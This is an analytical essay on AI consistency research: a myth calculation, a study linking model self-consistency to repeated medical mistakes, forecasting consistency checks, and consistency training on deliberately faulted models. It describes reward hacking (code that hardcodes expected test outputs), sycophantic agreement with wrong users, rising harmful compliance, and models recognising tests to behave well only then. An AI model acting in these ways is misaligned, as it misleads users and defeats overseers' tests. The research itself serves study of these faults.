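A small calculation shows that this condition isn't enough. Suppose 60% of the texts on a subject repeat a myth and 40% are accurate. Three questions relate to the myth. Texts that repeat it give the mythical answer to each question 90% of the time, and accurate texts give the right answer 90% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies gives the sets of answers the following probabilities:

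| Answers to the three questions | Probability | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| All mythical | 0.438 | 1.19 bits |
| All right | 0.292 | 1.78 bits |
| One particular answer right, two mythical | 0.052 | 4.26 bits |
| One particular answer mythical, two right | 0.038 | 4.73 bits |

The true set takes 1.78 bits, which meets the condition because an average set drawn from this model takes 2.24. The most coherent set is still the one with three false answers. If the model answered each question separately by sampling, it would be right 42% of the time and would sometimes contradict itself. Choosing the most coherent set would remove the contradictions but reduce its accuracy to zero. If 60% of the texts were accurate instead, the same procedure would raise accuracy from 58% to 100%.

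A single trusted answer would be enough to reverse the result. If someone fixes one answer as correct, the most probable outcome is that the other two are also correct (a probability of 0.292, compared with 0.052 for both repeating the myth). The links between answers can spread a correction as well as a myth, but the correction has to come from outside the model.

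## When consistent answers are wrong

The myth calculation used invented numbers, but studies have also found real models giving consistent answers that are wrong. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Marina Mancoridis and Zoë Hitzig report that models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more medical mistakes.

### Models that agree with themselves and repeat medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read a benchmark question and named a concept that the question relied on, such as Bayes' rule. It then tried to write something with a required property and judged in a separate prompt whether it had succeeded. The researchers designed 12 such tests and ran them 3,951 times on 491 concepts.

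In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to answer it. In another, it gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and has to recognise that the reasoning is incomplete. In a third, it describes an example of a concept and checks its own description. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed several attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch, such as being clearly marked, then denied that the line had all of them.

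Because guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others, they rescaled each result:

consistency = (agreement − agreement expected from guessing) / (1 − agreement expected from guessing)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than guessing. On average, the models scored 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept but −0.08 on the test of incomplete reasoning.

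The medical part used 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that AI systems had made in conversations with patients. In one case, a patient with heart disease described chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms fitted anxiety and suggested emergency care only if certain warning signs appeared. The clinicians wanted urgent safety instructions first.

Mancoridis and Hitzig sorted the mistakes under 49 medical concepts, such as epilepsy, and calculated the share of each concept's mistakes that each model reproduced. They then fitted

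logit(Y) = β₀ + β₁ · A + β₂ · C

where Y is the expected share of mistakes reproduced, A is the model's accuracy on medical exam questions about the concept and C is its consistency on the concept. They estimated β₂ at 1.116, so models with higher consistency reproduced more mistakes. The consistency scores had a standard deviation of 0.21. An increase of that size would multiply the odds of reproducing a mistake by about 1.26, for example raising the share from 50% to 56%.

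The evidence for this relation is weaker than the 440 combinations of model and concept suggest. Most of it comes from differences between models, and there were probably only nine models. (One appendix lists ten, but another says that Gemini 3 Pro dropped out, and 9 × 49 is 441.) When Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed only for correlation between results on the same concept, the p-value was below one in a million. When they also allowed for correlation between results from the same model, it rose to 0.036. Standard errors calculated this way tend to be too small with so few models, so even 0.036 may be too low.

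They also gave each model its own baseline, so that it was compared only with itself. The coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). More consistent models tended to reproduce more mistakes overall, but a given model didn't reproduce noticeably more of them on the concepts where it was most consistent. A developer could not use these scores to predict which medical topics a particular model would get wrong.

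This second result doesn't rule out a relation within a model, because the scores for single concepts are so noisy that the analysis could easily miss one. The published spreads imply that each test produced only one pass or fail per model and concept. If the 12 results were unrelated, their average would still have a standard deviation of about 0.19, close to the observed 0.21.

### How a tendency to say yes could produce the pattern

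The study is observational, meaning nobody changed a model's consistency to see whether its mistakes changed too. The models also differ in age, training and style, and any of these could affect both measures. The researchers adjusted for medical knowledge, but the models already averaged 90% on the exam questions, and some of the mistakes were omissions by a model that seemed to know the relevant medicine.

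A tendency to say yes is one possible cause. In 10 of the 12 tests, the model judges its own output by answering yes or no, and "yes" always counts as consistent. This holds even when the model has deliberately written something wrong, because the question is then whether the text is an *invalid* example or the reasoning is incorrect. A model that said yes 95% of the time without reading the text would score 0.90 on these tests, and one that said yes 70% of the time would score 0.40. The correction for guessing doesn't prevent this, because it is based on a guessing model saying yes half the time.

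The same tendency could lead a model to accept a patient's suggestion that chest tightness is only anxiety. The model would then score higher on consistency and reproduce more mistakes, even if it applied medical concepts no more consistently than other models. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't separated this tendency from real consistency. When they repeated 200 of the tests five times, 92% of the judgments matched the most common judgment for that test, but a model that habitually says yes would give equally repeatable judgments. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by making the consistent reply unpredictable.

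The result depends most on the test of incomplete reasoning. Without it, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236. Mancoridis and Hitzig note that many clinical mistakes about urgency are also incomplete answers, which point in the right direction but leave out a crucial warning. But a model passes this test by recognising that an answer is incomplete, so one would expect models that pass to make fewer such mistakes. A general tendency to say yes would explain the positive relation more easily, though the data can't confirm that explanation.

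### Forecasts that contradict each other

Studies of forecasting have found the opposite relation, in a setting where saying yes too often counts against a model. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of future events and checked whether the answers obeyed the rules of probability (*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, 2024).

In one of their examples, a forecaster gives the Democratic and Republican parties a 60% chance each of winning the same US presidential election. If it bets at those odds, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the Democrats win, and another 60 cents for one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. At most one ticket can pay out, so the forecaster spends $1.20 and gets back at most $1, losing at least 20 cents whoever wins. The seller can make this profit without knowing anything about politics.

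Paleka and colleagues measure an inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee in a particular kind of prediction market. If the forecaster gives an event the probability a and its negation the probability b, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 · ln(√(a · (1 − b)) + √((1 − a) · b))

V is zero when a and b add up to 1. It is about 0.01, the threshold for a violation, when a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, and about 0.04 when both are 0.6. V is larger for the same gap when one of the probabilities is near 0 or 1. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but V is more than five times as large for the second pair.

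They used ten checks in all. The conditional check, for example, requires that

p(P) · p(Q given P) = p(P and Q)

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from prediction websites and gave clearly different probabilities for two wordings of the same question 56% of the time.

They related consistency to accuracy using questions about events from mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25.

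Models with fewer violations generally had better Brier scores. Across all ten checks, the correlation between violation size and Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the set of questions and the measure of inconsistency. Errors on a general knowledge test were less closely related to the Brier score, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.55. The conditional check had the strongest correlation, 0.92, on the questions from prediction websites. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions based on news articles.

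Like the medical study, this one compares a small number of models. Paleka and colleagues caution that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. But a general tendency to answer yes can't explain their result in the same way, because a model that gives a high probability to every event it is asked about will also give one to the event's negation, and so fail the check.

### What happens when forecasts have to agree

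Paleka and colleagues went further than the medical study by making a forecaster more consistent and measuring whether it became more accurate. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, generates related ones, and gets a forecast for each from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. It then moves the forecasts to the consistent set of probabilities that would earn the guaranteed profit.

Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 0.8 and its negation a probability of 0.5. The second answer implies that the event has a probability of 0.5. The program averages the log odds of the two estimates, which gives a probability of 0.67. If the event happens, the squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.11. If it doesn't happen, the error falls from 0.64 to 0.44. The adjustment therefore helps only when the related answer moves the forecast toward the actual outcome.

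The table shows results for the questions based on news articles. "Expected evidence" is a check of whether a forecast equals the average of the forecasts for two cases, one where some other event happens and one where it doesn't, weighted by how likely each case is. The program applied each adjustment four times.

| Checks used for adjustment | Violations of those checks | Average violation over all ten checks | Brier score |
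|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6%, 27% → 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Adjusting for negation nearly eliminated those contradictions, but it made the forecasts less accurate and created other contradictions. Violations of the upper and lower limits on the probability of "P and Q", such as rating it more likely than P alone, rose from 20% to 65%. Adjusting for paraphrases improved accuracy slightly, perhaps because averaging several wordings of a question removes some random variation. Asking about the negation may instead add errors, if the model is worse at answering negated questions. Paleka and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

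They also point out that a forecaster could pass the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks by answering 50% to every question, but it would fail the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. They expect that it would be hard for a model to satisfy many different checks without a coherent picture of the world, and suggest choosing checks at random for each question or training a second model to find ones the forecaster will fail. These remedies make it harder to pass with uninformative answers, but a forecaster could still give wrong probabilities that pass every check.

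### Consistency training on models with known faults

ArbitrageForecaster adjusts a model's answers and leaves the model unchanged. Training a model to be consistent could have more lasting effects. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models that they had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and each had one of four faults:

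- **Reward hacking.** The model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. It might write a program that contains the expected test results but can't compute them.
- **Emergent misalignment.** After training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, the model behaves harmfully on other subjects too.
- **Sycophancy.** The model agrees with users who are wrong. Asked "I think GCD(48, 18) is 8. Is that right?", it says yes, although the greatest common divisor is 6.
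- **Spurious correlation.** The model relies on a misleading clue, such as judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions the ambience.

Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency methods. Five produce pseudo-labels and train the model on them. One of these five has the model write three answers and keeps the one it gave the highest average log probability, and another has the model revise its own draft. One of the five also uses a separate ranking model, and another uses GPT-4o mini to decide whether answers agree.

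The other two methods use pairs of prompts. One prompt contains only a question, and the other adds something that might bias the answer, such as the user's opinion. *Bias-augmented consistency training* trains the model to respond to the second prompt as it would to the first. *Activation consistency training* makes the model's internal activations similar for both prompts.

The table shows the share of runs in which the fault became less common, with the average change in percentage points in brackets.

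| Fault | All seven methods | Activation consistency | Bias-augmented consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but made sycophancy worse in about three quarters of runs. The two methods with paired prompts account for much of the improvement in reward hacking. The published counts imply that the five pseudo-label methods reduced it in only about 53% of their runs, although two of them did so in 74%. (Africa and Mani give a total of 602 runs, but their counts for the four faults add up to 682.)

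The increase in sycophancy is surprising because earlier researchers had used the paired-prompt methods to reduce it. Africa and Mani explain that those researchers started with models that usually answered the plain question well. Africa and Mani's own models were already sycophantic, so their answers to the plain questions were often sycophantic too, and training copied this fault to the other prompts. The result depends on whether the copied answer is the better one, as it does when a program corrects a draft with isolated answers.

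### When choosing the highest score makes a fault worse

Some consistency methods generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that, under a simple condition, this makes a fault more common. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s has the fault. If η never falls as s rises, the highest-scoring of k independent answers is at least as likely to have the fault as a single answer, and this probability never falls as k grows. If η never rises with s, choosing the highest score has the opposite effect.

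Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one. If 50% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic and 30% of the low-scoring ones are, a single answer is sycophantic 40% of the time. With three answers, the program picks a high-scoring one unless all three scores are low, which happens one time in eight. The chosen answer is then sycophantic with a probability of

7/8 × 50% + 1/8 × 30% = 47.5%

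If the two percentages were swapped, the result would be 32.5%. Generating more answers would raise the first figure towards 50% but not above it, because selection can't make the fault more common than it is among the highest-scoring answers.

For most combinations of fault and method, Africa and Mani found that η varied by less than 10 percentage points over the range of scores. In those cases, selection alone could change the fault rate by less than 10 points, too little to explain the largest changes they saw. They also tested reward hacking with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on a single answer per question, which left nothing to select from, worked about as well as training with any larger number. It reduced the fault by 22 points with one method and 17 with another.

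In a control experiment, four models trained on their own most probable answers, without scoring or checking them. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from training a model on its own output, even without a consistency check.

The control matches the direction of the changes better than their size. It reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points on average, while the method that uses a separate ranking model reduced it by 27.7. It changed emergent misalignment by only 0.8 points on average, compared with 5.3 for the method in which the model revises its drafts.

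Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points with the control but rose with the consistency methods, by 4.2 points when the model kept the most probable of its three answers and by 7.8 when it revised its drafts. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection cause the increase. This is somewhat at odds with their finding that scores are little help in identifying which answers have a fault. The revision method also doesn't choose between candidates, so revising a draft may make a model more sycophantic for some other reason.

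They suggest that the faults respond differently because reward hacking takes many forms, while sycophantic replies nearly always follow the same pattern of praise and confirmation. They found that the training answers written by a small and a large Llama model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Wilson and colleagues found something similar with pseudo-labels in mathematics, where scattered errors largely cancelled out and systematic ones added up.

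All of these faults were artificial. The effect on sycophancy also depended heavily on earlier training. In Llama base models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average. In versions that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, the average change was −0.2 points. A developer who starts with an ordinary assistant may therefore see little or no increase.

After consistency training, the average score on a test of whether models help with harmful requests also rose, from 0.003 to 0.113. It increased in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who measured only reward hacking could see an improvement and miss this change.

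### The case for training models to be consistent

Pres and colleagues cite these results on sycophancy but still argue that developers should train models for consistency. Their general objective covers any number of related prompts. For prompts x₁ to xₙ and replies y₁ to yₙ, the aim is to maximise the expected value of

φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)

where φ is higher when the replies fit together. In many cases, φ can take the form of a rule: if the prompts are related in a certain way, the replies must be related in a corresponding way. To reduce sycophancy, for example, the prompts could ask the same question with different user opinions, and the replies would have to mean the same thing. For factual knowledge, if two statements contradict each other, the model should not call both true.

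They argue that training on one answer at a time is unlikely to remove such failures. A sycophantic reply can look reasonable by itself, and the problem becomes clear only when someone compares it with the reply to a user with the opposite opinion. They accept that consistency could emerge from ordinary training if the examples covered enough situations. But developers have already used much of the available text, and models still contradict themselves.

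This argument is strongest for tasks with no single right answer, such as giving feedback on an essay. For questions of fact, comparing answers is useful mainly when nobody has the correct one. In the greatest common divisor example, a marker who knows that the answer is 6 can reject "Yes, 8 is right" without seeing any other reply.

Because vague replies also satisfy φ, Pres and colleagues would train for consistency and an ordinary objective together:

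maximise L + λ · E[φ]

where L measures performance on the ordinary objective, E[φ] is the average consistency and λ sets how much consistency counts. They also suggest adding consistency training at a later stage, with a penalty if the model moves too far from its earlier behaviour.

A large λ can favor a vague model over a more useful one. Suppose a vague model scores 0.2 on the ordinary objective and never contradicts itself, so its E[φ] is 0. A more useful model scores 0.7 but contradicts itself in a fifth of cases, so its E[φ] is −0.2. With λ = 1, the useful model has the higher total, 0.5 to 0.2. With λ = 4, its total falls to −0.1, below the vague model's 0.2.

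Joint training can also favour correct answers, as FLORA does with its labels, but only where the ordinary objective scores them higher than false ones. If no label or reward covers a question, a consistent false answer can score as well as a consistent true one.

One objection is that this approach only shifts the difficulty to defining φ and collecting related prompts. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers agree is much easier than writing consistent answers, and that language models can do the judging. This is probably true of strong models, but when Mündler and colleagues used Llama 2 70B to check ChatGPT's text for contradictions, it found fewer than half of them.

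A model trained to be consistent might also get worse at tasks where it should adapt to the context. Pres and colleagues call this an open question and say they want to remove specific harmful inconsistencies, not make models perfectly consistent. They think some loss of accuracy could be worthwhile if a model became easier to predict and audit. A developer whose main goal is truthfulness might not accept that loss.

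They also discuss the concern that pressure to be consistent everywhere could give a model a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise tests and behave well only during them. They reply that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately should be easier to oversee, and that deception becomes harder to sustain as the checks cover more situations. Africa and Mani did not test deceptive models but expect deception to be a coherent, goal-directed fault. In their experiments, sycophancy was the most coherent fault, and consistency training usually made it worse.
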